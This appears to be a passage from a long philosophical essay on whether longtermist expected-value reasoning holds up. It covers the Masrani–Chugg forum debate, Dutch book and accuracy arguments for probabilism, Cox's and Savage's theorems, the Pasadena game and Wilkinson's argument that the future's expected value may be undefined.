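The size of the future also matters less to the AI example than Chugg suggests when he says that longtermism would fail without enormous populations. In that example, $10,000 lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in ten billion, so the gift matches the 2.9 lives that bed nets would save once the expected number of future people reaches 29 billion. At roughly 130 million births a year, that many people would be born in a little over two centuries. The assumed 0.001 percent effect of $1 billion on the risk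 needs more support. Chugg's complaint is much stronger there, because nobody has ever measured what any sum of money does to the probability of an AI catastrophe.

The charge that nobody can justify the numbers to others is the most modest of the three, and the hardest to answer. Masrani says people may assume what they like, but someone who wants others to accept her assumptions has to defend them. In his view, citing experts doesn't remove this burden, because she must then explain why she consulted AI researchers and not theologians who study the end of the world. Another commenter on Chugg's essay, who was friendly to Bayesian reasoning, conceded much of this. The commenter thought it nearly impossible to choose a starting credence objectively, and that choice decides the answer when there is too little evidence to bring people with different credences close together.

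This should worry a minister who spends public money more than it worries Shivani, who is spending her own. It also supports a weaker conclusion than Masrani and Chugg want, because a person may be right to act on a judgement she cannot justify to others. For example, a woman may be right not to lend her brother money even if she cannot prove to her neighbours that he is unreliable.

### Whether experience could refute longtermism

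Chugg also compares longtermists to astrologers. An astrologer who predicts that struggle lies ahead can never be proved wrong, and Chugg thinks the same is true of a longtermist, because she can answer any counterargument by claiming that the future holds an enormous number of people.

A commenter named Jack suggested a discovery that should stop people from expecting a vast future. Nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations, although the galaxy is old and has billions of planets. The best explanation might turn out to be that nearly all civilisations die out before they settle space. Chugg replied that a Bayesian would give this explanation only some probability, so the future could still be vast in expectation. He is right about the arithmetic. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that humanity will die out early, but who allows for 10²⁴ future people otherwise, still expects 10²¹.

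Jack granted this, but only for people who let very small probabilities of enormous value decide what they do. He noted that Greaves and MacAskill seem uncomfortable with that themselves. The complaint is now about fanaticism rather than missing evidence, since both men take the 0.1 percent for granted and argue about how much it should count.

Chugg conceded that longtermist claims are "technically falsifiable" and suggested calling them "easily varied" instead. This is Deutsch's criterion, and it makes a better objection. Another reader had pointed out that astronomers make respectable predictions about the Sun that nobody can check for billions of years. But those predictions are hard to vary, because the theory behind them must also fit other stars, which astronomers can observe at every age. Longtermist claims can't be constrained in this way, because we have no other civilisations to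 observe.

Jack replied that an estimate people could adjust to suit their conclusion is a problem only if they do adjust it, and he did not expect Greaves and MacAskill to inflate theirs. Half a year later they raised their main estimate a billionfold, but they also published results for their restricted estimate, on which two of their own examples do less good than bed nets. The increase may look like what Chugg had warned of, but people willing to accept any number that saved their conclusion would have had no reason to include those results.

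Linch, another commenter, proposed testing forecasters rather than individual forecasts, by checking how their predictions on other questions had turned out. Chugg did not want to rely on "the authority of past performance" and preferred to judge the arguments directly. That is a strange position for someone who wants probabilities to be based on data, because a track record is data about how accurate a person's probabilities are.

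Linch admitted that track records have limits, and thought that direct checks stop being meaningful somewhere between one in a thousand and 10⁻¹⁹. To tell a forecaster who correctly says "one in a thousand" from one who should have said "one in five hundred", a judge would need something like ten thousand of their predictions, of which about ten would come true in the first case and about twenty in the second. Shivani's decision depended on whether her gift would shift humanity's chances by more or less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, and no forecaster will ever have a record at that scale. A good record on larger probabilities might show that she has sound judgement in general, but not that this estimate is right to within a factor of a thousand.

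### Party guests, dice and Genghis Khan

According to Masrani, the most common reply on the forum was that his argument proves too much, meaning that it would also establish something absurd. Max Daniel said that if the argument were right, he could not assign probabilities to the number of guests at his Christmas party the next day. His housemate might come in and shout any number, so even a single evening has infinitely many possible versions. Daniel ignored nearly all of them and thought only about how many people would turn up, and he saw no reason why a longtermist could not do the same for the number of people alive in a trillion years.

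The philosopher Elliott Thornley imagined a choice between betting that a six-sided die will land on 1 and betting that a twenty-sided die will. If neither outcome had a probability, the two bets would be equally good, but the six-sided die is plainly the better choice. Chugg answered that a die has a short list of outcomes, while nobody can list the possible futures of humanity. Thornley replied that a longtermist can use a short list too, because humanity will either go extinct before 2100 or not.

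These examples are a good answer to the claim that the future has too many possibilities to reason about, but a weaker answer to the demand for data. Daniel knows whom he invited and how often his friends cancel, and a die's symmetry is a good reason to treat its faces alike. Dividing the future in two gives Thornley possibilities to assign probabilities to, but no basis for choosing those probabilities. Masrani confirmed in the thread that this was his real complaint, since without data nobody can tell which way of assigning probabilities is right.

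Thornley's other example is a choice between betting that next year's population will be at least 7 billion and betting that it will be at least 8 billion. Anyone should choose the first bet. Another commenter noted that this follows from logic alone, since a world with 8 billion people also has 7 billion. A person can therefore rank some prospects without knowing anything about them or assigning them probabilities.

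Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtermist with a background in mathematics, mentioned seat belts and financial traders. Road accidents supply plenty of data on seat belts. Traders are a harder case for Masrani, because they use their own probabilities, sometimes for events with no close precedent. But traders soon find out from their losses when their judgement is bad, and a longtermist has no such losses to learn from.

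Chugg himself supplied the most useful test case when he asked a commenter called Michael whether he would commit to a belief about what Genghis Khan was thinking on his seventeenth birthday, expecting him to say no. Michael said he would bet that Khan thought about food that day, and would give odds of more than a billion to one that Khan did not think about digital computers. Both bets are obviously good, even though nobody has a record of Khan's thoughts that day.

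An explanationist can say that Michael has an excellent explanation, because everyone gets hungry and nobody in the twelfth century had heard of a computer. That is true, but it means that general knowledge can support a probability for an event that left no data of its own. People also have general knowledge that is relevant to the future, such as that states have fought wars throughout history and that several now own nuclear weapons. If the first step of the argument requires a dataset about the event itself, it rules out Michael's bets. If general knowledge is enough, then people have some basis for probabilities about the future, and the question is how much that knowledge supports, which is far less for the year one million than for Khan's breakfast.

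Chugg faced this difficulty when a reader asked him about a friend who was trying to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war before 2100. He called the attempt fruitless, because history isn't a series of repeated trials and a war would depend on what people come to believe and know. He still thought there were good arguments for working on the threat: nuclear weapons exist, one country has used them in war, several have threatened to use them, and procedures exist for launching them.

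A critic asked why anyone should work on the risk of nuclear war if nobody can rationally put a probability on it. Chugg asked in reply whether Andrew Wiles could have put a probability on solving Fermat's Last Theorem, and whether he should have left it alone if he couldn't. Wiles didn't need a number, but he did act on a reason to think his chances had improved. He took up the problem in earnest in 1986, just after Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, Wiles's own field. The next objection was that someone who would not even say that the chance of war was above 0.000000000001 percent had no good case for working on it instead of painting a wall blue. Chugg's facts about nuclear weapons do make a case, but only because they make war more likely than it would otherwise be. A Bayesian would say that he is describing a credence without giving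 its value.

### What instrumentalism rules out

Masrani answers the charge that his argument proves too much by appealing to instrumentalism about probability. He can assign a probability of one in six to a die roll, and let Daniel plan for his guests, because those assumptions are useful. He rejects the rule that a person must have a credence about everything. Without that rule, he can decline to assign probabilities to the far future and still assign them to dice rolls.

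Instrumentalism lets Masrani avoid the absurd conclusion, but it doesn't refute the longtermist, who can be an instrumentalist too. She can say that she finds it useful to assume a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. Masrani anticipates this kind of reply and calls it "perfectly legitimate", adding only that she must now defend her assumption against other people's, with data or a physical theory. Most Bayesians would agree that she should defend it. The disagreement is about how good the defence has to be before the number deserves any weight, and instrumentalism doesn't settle that. To settle it, Masrani has to return to the first step of his original argument, which was the claim in dispute.

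Masrani also says that people can argue about whether an assumption is reasonable in itself, and also measure whether it is useful. If so, a longtermist may offer arguments that are neither data nor physics. She might say that new technologies have often surprised their makers, or that states in an arms race tend to neglect safety. These arguments are open to criticism, as a follower of Popper should want.

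Usefulness is harder to apply, because nobody can measure whether an assumption helped people who will live in a million years. This counts equally against Shivani's 1 percent and any assumption that her gift will have no lasting effect. Masrani would say that he assumes neither. Chugg told Michael that some things are unknowable, and that people should concentrate on solving present problems and correcting their mistakes. Michael asked what Chugg would do differently if he were confident that the future held only 10¹² people, instead of having no idea how many. The question is fair, because someone who was confident that she could not affect the far future would also concentrate on present problems.

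Masrani's rule that people should compare subjective probabilities only with each other has a similar weakness. It leaves Shivani with one ranking of measured projects and another of speculative ones, but no guidance on how to divide $10,000 between the two kinds. The rule also doesn't clearly favour bed nets. Children who survive malaria grow up, have families and change their countries in ways that nobody has measured. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the 2019 example compares the long-run effects of one gift with only the short-run effects of the other. A fair comparison would include the long-run effects of nets, which are as speculative as those of AI safety work.

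Chugg has a joke about the two schools, which he admits is unfair to Bayesians. Bob is in a bar, trying to estimate the probability that Carol, who is serving, has children. He starts at one half, adjusts for her age, her car and her marriage, and calculates 64.745 percent on a napkin, whereas Alice just asks Carol.

Alice has the better method, and a sensible Bayesian would use it too, because Carol's answer is more informative than any calculation on a napkin. But a donor who has to choose between AI safety and bed nets this year can't use it, because she has nobody to ask. A commenter named Mauricio thought that much of the quarrel arose because Masrani and Chugg were asking how people create knowledge, while their opponents were asking which bets to take with the knowledge they have. He agreed that made-up numbers create no knowledge. On his account, a 25 percent credence in an event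 is only a threshold for betting on it, so a bet is worth taking if it could win more than three times what it could lose. Someone with no consistent threshold may refuse a bet on an event and later accept a worse one on the same event, and Bayesians cite such mistakes to argue that rational people must have credences.

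## Whether rational beliefs must be probabilities

In the forum thread, Thornley also told Masrani that refusing to assign probabilities is itself irrational. He wrote that people who assign no probability to claims like "There will exist at least 10¹⁶ people in the future" can be "Dutch-booked and accuracy-dominated". He added that every reasonable-seeming set of probabilities favours longtermist projects. Masrani quotes this reply at the start of his essay answering it, *The Credence Assumption*. Bayesians also appeal to a theorem that the physicist Richard Cox published in 1946, which gives Masrani a third argument to answer.

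All of them are arguments for probabilism, the view that a rational person's credences obey the axioms of probability. No credence may be below 0. A tautology, such as "either it will rain or it won't", must have credence 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the credences in each. So the credences in a claim and its negation must add up to 1.

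### Dutch books

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. The argument assumes that a person's credence in a claim is also the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Suppose Shivani has credence 0.9 that there will be a world government by 2100, and also 0.9 that there won't. She will pay 90 cents for a ticket on each:

| | World government | No world government |
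|---|---|---|
| Ticket for a world government | +$0.10 | −$0.90 |
| Ticket against one | −$0.90 | +$0.10 |
| Both tickets | −$0.80 | −$0.80 |

She has paid $1.80 for a guaranteed $1.00. The numbers are Masrani's, although his example uses a different claim. If both her credences had been 0.3, a bookmaker would have bought the tickets from her for 60 cents and collected a guaranteed dollar.

The mistake can be harder to spot. Suppose she gives a 20 percent chance to extinction from an engineered pandemic this century, 30 percent to extinction from AI, and only 40 percent to extinction from one or the other. The bookmaker sells her tickets on the first two for a total of 50 cents and buys a ticket on the third from her for 40 cents. If either catastrophe happens, she wins a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on another. If neither happens, no money changes hands after the initial sales,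 so she loses 10 cents in every case.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a bookmaker can guarantee a loss for anyone whose betting prices break the probability axioms. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms guarantees a loss. The argument needs both results, because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if people who did so could lose in the same way.

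Shivani can avoid the loss by refusing to bet, and she is unlikely to meet such a bookmaker anyway. But Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who first sketched the argument in 1926, seems to have thought that the bookmaker only exposes a deeper fault, which is that her valuations are inconsistent. The two tickets on a world government are together worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, yet she values them at $1.80. On this reading, she would be inconsistent even if nobody ever offered her a bet.

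But a person who would pay 90 cents for either ticket might not be willing to pay $1.80 for both. The encyclopedia's example is a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might take either of two $2 bets, but not both, because he could end up walking home.

The philosopher Brian Hedden has pointed out that the argument also assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Shivani arrives at a price of 90 cents only if she weights the possibility of losing by 0.1, which is one minus her credence in winning, but her actual credence in losing is 0.9. If she used that number, she would give equal weight to a gain of 10 cents and a loss of 90, and would refuse the bet. She would break even at 50 cents a ticket, and two tickets at that price would cost her $1.00, so she would lose nothing.

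#### The mirror image

In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, Hájek objects that the Dutch book argument and three others for probabilism, including the one from accuracy, are invalid as they stand. Each begins with a theorem that people whose credences are not probabilities face some bad result, and Hájek contends that each theorem has a mirror image. In the Dutch book case, if Shivani sells someone both tickets at her own prices, she collects $1.80 and pays out $1.00. Her incoherent credences guarantee her 80 cents, which by the same reasoning would be a reason to be incoherent.

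Hájek also supplied a repair, which lets people accept bets that look better than fair as well as those that look exactly fair. Someone with credence 0.5 in each claim would then sell both tickets at 90 cents each and make the same 80 cents. Shivani's incoherence therefore gives her no opportunity that a coherent person lacks, but still exposes her to the loss.

Anna Mahtani's *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* raises a problem about what counts as a guaranteed loss. "George Orwell is Eric Blair" is true in every possible world in which he exists, since both names belong to one man. A reader who is only 80 percent sure of it would sell a ticket that pays $1 if it's true for 80 cents. In one sense she is certain to lose 20 cents, though she is merely ignorant of a pen name. Mahtani considers several narrower senses of "guaranteed", finds no good way to choose among them, and concludes that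 the theorems can't justify any principle of rationality. That conclusion may be too strong, because Shivani's tickets lose on almost any reading, since logic alone ensures that exactly one of them pays.

### Accuracy

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, published an argument in 1998 that doesn't involve money. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the claim is true, or to 0 if it is false. One measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. It is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth, so lower scores are better.

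The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) illustrates the argument with someone who has credence 0.7 that a coin will land heads and 0.6 that it will land tails. It compares her with someone whose credences are 0.55 and 0.45:

| Credences (heads, tails) | Score if heads | Score if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.6 | 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 | 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 |
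| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The second person is more accurate however the coin lands. Philosophers say that her credences accuracy-dominate the first person's. Joyce proved that, for the Brier score and any other measure that meets his conditions, every set of credences that breaks the axioms is dominated by some set of probabilities. Under the Brier score, no set of probabilities is dominated. For example, someone with credences of 0.1 in heads and 0.9 in tails would score 1.62 if the coin landed heads, but only 0.02 if it landed tails, which is far better than either person in the table.

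The conclusion that the first person is irrational follows only if accuracy alone makes credences good or bad. An explanationist could reasonably deny this, because he cares whether anything supports a person's belief, and a guess can be close to the truth without any support.

Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, has a more technical doubt. He imagines someone who permits credences that are not probabilities, so long as impossible claims get 0, certain ones get 1, and no claim gets more credence than another claim that it implies. She evaluates a set of bets by starting from the worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, weighted by her credence in doing at least that well. With Shivani's credences, one 90-cent ticket comes out as fair:

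−$0.90 + ($1.00 × 0.9) = $0

But both tickets together come to −$0.80, because that is the best possible outcome. So if she already owns one, she will decline the other, and no bookmaker can trap her.

Accuracy arguments normally assume that someone whose credences are probabilities should not expect different credences to be more accurate than her own. Otherwise she would have a reason to change her mind without new evidence. Pruss's dissenter agrees, and extends the assumption to every set of credences that she considers rational. But if other credences dominated hers, she would know in advance that they were more accurate and would have to prefer them. So she can't accept any measure on which probabilities dominate all the alternatives. She rejects the Brier score, or gives up on finding a good measure at all.

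Rejecting a measure because of its results looks like special pleading, but a probabilist who limits the protection to probabilities is open to the same complaint. Pruss concludes that current accuracy arguments provide some evidence for probabilism, "but not very much". His dissenter still assigns a number to every claim, however, so her view does not support Masrani's.

### Cox's theorem

Cox asked what any sensible numerical scale of belief would have to look like. *The Credence Assumption* takes its statement of his theorem from the philosopher Mark Colyvan, which says that any measure of belief is isomorphic to a probability measure, so a person can convert her numbers into probabilities without losing their structure. For example, someone who measures belief in odds gives 3 to a claim she thinks is three times as likely to be true as false, and 1/3 to its negation. If she divides each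 number by one plus itself, she gets the probabilities 0.75 and 0.25.

Colyvan lists three assumptions:

1. Belief is a real-valued function, so each belief has a single number.
2. A person's belief in "not P" depends only on her belief in P.
3. Her belief in "P and Q" depends only on her belief in P given Q and her belief in Q.

Most of the mathematics comes from the third. Call the function that combines the two beliefs F. A person can work out her belief in "P and Q and R" by grouping the claims in two ways, and she should get the same answer from both:

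F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Here x is her belief in P given Q and R, y is her belief in Q given R, and z is her belief in R. Cox showed that if F is smooth and increasing, her numbers can be rescaled so that F is multiplication. This gives the usual rule that the probability of P and Q is the probability of P given Q times the probability of Q. He could then use the second assumption to choose the scale so that the numbers for a claim and its negation add up to 1.

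As Kevin Van Horn explains in a guide to the theorem that Masrani quotes, the first assumption, that a person has one number for each claim, implies that she can compare any two claims. She must find them equally plausible or find one more plausible than the other. But someone may have no view on whether a world government by 2200 is more likely than a cure for ageing by 2150, without thinking that the two are equally likely. Van Horn notes that the physicist E. T. Jaynes defended universal comparability on pragmatic grounds, while others have developed theories that do without it.

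### The credence assumption

Masrani declines to make the first assumption on Colyvan's list, that each belief has a number, which he calls "the credence assumption". Yudkowsky had called the laws of probability "laws, not suggestions". Masrani replies that real laws, such as the one against travelling faster than light, hold whether or not people assume them, whereas the Dutch book and accuracy dominance arguments apply only to people who grant the credence assumption.

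He is wrong to treat the other two arguments as consequences of Cox's theorem. Ramsey wrote the Dutch book argument twenty years before Cox's paper appeared, and Joyce's argument rests on a theorem of its own. But he is right that they share its starting point. The Dutch book theorem begins with a set of betting prices, and Joyce's begins with a number for each proposition about which a person has an opinion. Both lead to the conclusion that something is wrong with these numbers if they are not probabilities. Thornley needed to show that something is wrong with a person who has no such numbers, and neither theorem supports that. Many Bayesians would not go as far as Thornley either. Mahtani observes that many theorists would resist the idea that people have credences in all possible claims.

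Masrani's contrast with physics, however, shows only that a person can refuse the assumption. He also has to show that refusing it is reasonable. No law of nature stops a person from believing a contradiction, but doing so is still unreasonable.

His main reason is that the assumption leads to paradoxes, such as the Pasadena game, a gamble with no defined expected value. He also lists more than ten other, varied paradoxes. The mere addition paradox, for example, is about whether a larger population with worse lives can be better than a smaller, happier one. Giving up credences would not help with this paradox, because it arises even when everyone knows exactly what will happen.

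Having no opinions also guarantees having no inconsistent ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that it is more rational to avoid inconsistency by "refusing to have an opinion in the face of evidence". A juror who declined to form any view after a month of testimony would not be admirably cautious. Explanationists will answer that we have no such evidence about the year one million. That answer makes their case for abstaining depend on the lack of evidence, so the case is weaker for nearer events, about which people know more.

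### When someone has to act

Shivani can refuse a bookmaker's bets, but she still has to do something with her $10,000, even if she only leaves it in the bank. Bayesians think it is therefore pointless for her to refuse to state a probability, because her choice will show what she believes.

The statistician Leonard Savage developed this idea most fully in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's preferences among gambles satisfy certain axioms, she acts as though she had a probability for every relevant event and maximised expected value, with value measured on her own scale. She doesn't need to know that she has these probabilities, but she must either prefer one of any two options or be completely indifferent between them. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) describes this as the "very strong assumption" that she is always ready to take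 one side or the other of any bet, and he questions whether any financier has ever felt bound to do so.

Someone who breaks this assumption can still avoid a sure loss. Suppose a cautious trader will buy a ticket that pays $1 if there is a world government for at most 20 cents, and sell one for no less than 60. At prices in between, she neither buys nor sells. To be consistent, she will buy the opposite ticket for at most 40 cents and sell it for no less than 80. The two tickets together always pay $1, and she buys the pair for at most 60 cents and sells it for at least $1.40. No Dutch book is possible, although she has no single credence in a world government. Philosophers have proposed several rules for making decisions with ranges like hers.

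She would need a single number for each ticket if a rule forced her to post one price at which an opponent out to make money could choose to buy or sell. In that case, she would be wise to post prices that obey the axioms. Donors and governments have to choose, but they rarely face someone else who picks which side of the bet they take.

They do make many choices over time, and refusing to state a credence doesn't prevent those choices from conflicting. Suppose Shivani sells a $100 ticket on a world government for $20 because the idea strikes her as fanciful. A year later she has learned nothing new, but she is in a different mood and buys the same ticket back for $40. She is certain to be $20 poorer. She can avoid such losses without a precise credence, but she needs steady price thresholds, or at least the habit of checking each new deal against those she has already made, as Pruss's dissenter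 does.

So a person can decline to give a number without being open to exploitation, but she still has to decide. Suppose a health minister can spend $10 million on laboratory safety, and accepts that this would halve the chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The programme is worth its price in expected value if the chance of an accident is above one in 5,000:

$10 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 0.0002

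If she turns the programme down, she does what a Bayesian with a lower credence would do. She may insist that she has no such credence, and one refusal can't prove that she does, since she might have had some other reason. But if she had no other reason, she still hasn't explained why she refused, which is the most important question.

Masrani proposes instead that we ask people for advice and let criticism eliminate bad ideas, much as natural selection eliminates bad mutations. Following Deutsch, he says that choosing by formula from a fixed list leaves out the most important part of a decision, creating new options. This is good advice for the minister, who might find a safety measure that costs a tenth as much, but it doesn't help her choose if the budget is due and nobody has found one.

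A friend complained to Masrani that without an explicit rule he could endorse any conclusion he liked. Masrani replied that criticism isn't arbitrary, and that anyone who doubts this should tell their family that they plan to take up drinking and driving for fun. The family would certainly object, but they could draw on a great deal of evidence about drunk drivers. It is less clear that criticism would lead people to agree about a world government in 2100, because they can disagree about it for years without anyone making an obvious mistake.

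### Small and large worlds

Savage said that applying his theory outside small worlds would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, recounts how Savage explained the theory's limits with two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world, a person can always look before she leaps, but in a large world she can't cross some bridges until she comes to them.

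The restriction follows from Savage's reasons for valuing consistency. On Binmore's account, Savage expected people to start from gut feelings and then test them. A person considers everything she might learn later and asks what she would believe in each case. If her answers conflict, she has grounds to distrust her feelings and revises them until the conflicts are gone. Savage did this himself when the economist Maurice Allais showed him that his answers to a set of choices broke his own axioms. A person has probabilities that deserve to guide her only after she has done this work, and she can complete it only if she can foresee everything she might learn.

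She can come close in a card game. Binmore thinks she has no chance in science, where people can't even guess which possibilities they will later take seriously. Nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. When such an idea comes up, a person may need to rethink her existing probabilities, and Savage's defence of updating by Bayes' theorem no longer applies. This argument is similar to Popper's about future knowledge, but it comes from within decision theory.

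If Newton's physics was a large world in Savage's sense, the next million years of human history must be one too. It remains large even if we follow Thornley's suggestion and divide the future into "extinct before 2100" and "not extinct before 2100". Besides these two outcomes, Savage's test covers everything people might learn along the way, including discoveries that would change their view of the risks.

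The founder of modern Bayesian decision theory therefore partly agrees with the explanationists. Binmore, though, would not accept their conclusion that the calculations are empty. He thinks Bayesian decision theory is still arguably as good a modelling tool as any other, and he objects only to the claim that it is the one rational way to decide in all situations. Masrani's instrumentalism is much the same view of probability, and a longtermist can hold it too, as long as she doesn't call people irrational for rejecting her model.

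Savage's axioms would not help a donor choose her probabilities even in a small world. Binmore gives the example of a gambler who feels lucky at roulette. If she bets consistently on her feeling, she satisfies the axioms as well as someone who uses the true odds, although she will probably lose more money. One donor may put the chance of extinction through AI at 5 percent and another at 10⁻¹⁹ percent. As long as each assigns the remaining probability to AI not causing extinction, no bookmaker can guarantee a profit from either of them, neither accuracy-dominates the other, and both satisfy Cox's theorem. Thornley's claim that all "reasonable-seeming" probabilities favour longtermism can hold only if the second donor's probabilities are excluded, and none of the three arguments shows that they are less reasonable than the first donor's.

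## Infinite futures and undefined expected values

Masrani also argues mathematically that the expected value of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures. This argument would defeat Shivani's calculation even if she had excellent reasons for every probability in it. In the forum thread under his first essay, he compared her choice to weighing 3 lives against "NaN", short for "not a number", which a computer returns when a calculation has no answer.

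### Why infinitely many futures are not enough

In Masrani's example, someone might shout any whole number tomorrow, each in a different possible future. Chugg added that the set of possible futures is "immeasurable", meaning it lacks the structure a probability distribution needs.

But infinitely many outcomes can have ordinary probabilities and an ordinary expected value. Suppose somebody will shout the number n with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so that "1" has a probability of one half, "2" a quarter and "3" an eighth. The probabilities add up to 1, and the expected number is

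1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2

In the same thread, Max Daniel gave the example of a radioactive atom. It could decay at any of infinitely many moments, yet physicists have good reasons to use a particular probability distribution for the time of decay. He pointed out that having infinitely many outcomes rules out only one way of assigning probabilities, which is to count the favourable outcomes and divide by the total. Some sets cannot be assigned a probability, but none arise when the outcomes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as Masrani's shouts can.

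Another commenter objected that the universe would end before anyone finished shouting most numbers. In *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)*, Masrani answers that he means possible futures, and that people account for physics later, by assigning probability zero to whatever it forbids. But if time is finite, only finitely many of his futures then have a positive probability, and a finite sum of finite values is always defined. He would do better to say that no Bayesian can be certain that time is finite.

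Whether an expected value exists depends on how good or bad the outcomes are relative to how unlikely they are. A commenter on Masrani's *Proving too much* (2021) gave a sufficient condition, which involves multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding up the good and bad outcomes separately. If both totals are finite, the expected value exists, however many outcomes there are. If the good outcomes add up to infinity and the bad ones to minus infinity, the expected value is undefined. This can happen with only two futures, if one is infinitely good and the other infinitely bad.

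### The Pasadena game

Masrani's stronger example is a gamble that the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek published in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss n, her payoff is

(−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n

She collects money if n is odd and pays if it is even:

| First head on toss | Probability | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$2 | +1 |
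| 2 | 1/4 | −$2 | −1/2 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +$2.67 | +1/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −$4 | −1/4 |

Adding the last column from the top gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now add the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

This approaches about 0.35, half as much, although both sums use every term exactly once. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. The series has a finite total only because gains and losses cancel, so the total depends on the order of the terms. Mathematicians call such a series conditionally convergent, and its terms can be arranged to give any total. To reach 100, for instance, we can add gains until the sum passes 100, then a single loss, then gains until it passes 100 again, and so on.

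The game's payoffs and probabilities don't determine an order for adding up the terms. The order of the tosses may look natural, but the player receives only one payoff, and a machine could offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities without tossing anything. If an expected value depends only on payoffs and probabilities, this game has no expected value.

The problem also affects other choices. Mark Colyvan and Hájek, whom Masrani quotes, describe someone deciding between pizza and Chinese food. Suppose she thinks ordering pizza has a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to her playing the Pasadena game. Multiplying the game's infinite gains and infinite losses by a trillionth leaves both infinite, so they still have no definite sum, and ordering pizza has no defined expected value. The same is true of Chinese food. She can't easily avoid this by giving the game a probability of zero,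 because Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability from zero, whatever the evidence. Bayesians therefore tend to reserve zero for strict impossibilities.

Masrani thinks the Pasadena game refutes only the rule that people must have a credence about everything, and a longtermist who gives up that rule can ignore the game as easily as he can. One commenter saw no reason to think that Pasadena games are more likely in a thousand years than today. If they aren't, the game is as much a problem for everyday decisions, such as what to have for dinner, as for decisions about the far future.

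### A future without an expected value

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (*Ergo*, 2026), Wilkinson argues that the expected value of the future could be undefined, like that of the Pasadena game, even if no one ever faces such a contrived gamble. He grants that a person may know that the game will never be played, perhaps because physics forbids it.

He picks a time so distant that nobody has evidence about particular events after it, and then models what might follow if life survives until then:

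- Life spreads into separate clusters, and the expansion of the universe eventually carries them so far apart that nothing in one can affect another.
- Each cluster has a constant chance of dying out in any year, and a chance at least as high of founding a new cluster.
- The total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, added together.
- The average year in a cluster is equally likely to be good or bad.

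Wilkinson replaces the exact result with a simpler distribution that he calls the Aquila game. The probability density of a total value v is

p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|)

where a and b are positive constants. For large values, the chance of a future worth more than v falls in proportion to 1/√v. So futures a hundred times as valuable are only ten times less likely, and they contribute ten times as much to the expected value. The contribution of the good futures has no limit, nor does that of the bad ones.

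The model yields this distribution only if clusters die out and multiply at exactly the same rate. If they multiply faster, they might never all die out, and the total would then be infinite, a possibility Wilkinson wanted to set aside. If they die out faster, the expected total is finite. An exact match would be a fluke, but his conclusion can still hold without one if people are unsure of the rates. When the yearly death rate exceeds the birth rate by a small gap g, the lifetimes of one cluster and all its descendants add up to an expected 1/g years. Suppose someone thinks that every gap from zero up to some limit is equally likely. Gaps ten times smaller are then ten times less likely but make the expected total ten times larger, so each tenfold range of gaps adds the same amount to the overall expected total, which grows without limit as smaller gaps are included.

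Two objections are that growth without limit may be physically impossible and that a single disaster might be able to reach every cluster. Wilkinson replies that nobody knows either claim to be true, so we should give some positive probability to a future in which growth is unlimited and no single disaster can reach every cluster, and that any positive probability is enough to leave the expected value undefined. He also allows that good futures may be more likely than bad ones, or the reverse, but this makes the distribution lopsided without giving it an expected value.

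An explanationist would refuse the step from "nobody knows" to "some positive probability", because ignorance is neither data nor an explanation. A strict Bayesian would find it much harder to refuse. If she accepts it, she can't say that saving a child is better than doing nothing. She can't even say that two breakfast cereals are equally good when choosing between them makes no difference to the future, because both have an undefined expected value. In an earlier version of the paper, Wilkinson (2022) wrote that the usual premises of longtermism, including expected value theory, "imply no practical verdicts at all".

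### Two ways to repair the theory

One way to avoid undefined expectations is to give extreme outcomes less weight. If an outcome's weight rises only with the cube root of its value, a future a thousand times better counts ten times as much, and the Aquila game has a definite expectation. (Wilkinson illustrates the idea with a square root, which grows slightly too fast for this game.) But weighting outcomes this way means giving up neutrality about risk. Wilkinson worries that people would choose an attitude to risk because of the particular gambles they happen to face, when they should work it out from simple cases where their intuitions are clear.

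He prefers to extend expected value theory. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, ignore the worst 1 percent and the best 1 percent, and add up what remains, weighted by probability. Then do the same with 0.1 percent, 0.01 percent and so on. If the answers approach a limit, that limit is the option's "invariant value":

IV = lim (ε → 0) ∫ v(P) dP, taken from P = ε to P = 1 − ε

Here v(P) is the value of the outcome a fraction P of the way up the ranking. In the symmetrical Aquila game, the good and bad outcomes that remain always cancel, so its invariant value is 0. If someone saves a child and the rest of the distribution stays the same, the option is worth exactly that child's life. To compare more complicated options, Wilkinson applies the same procedure to the difference between them. When an ordinary expected value exists, the method gives the same answer.

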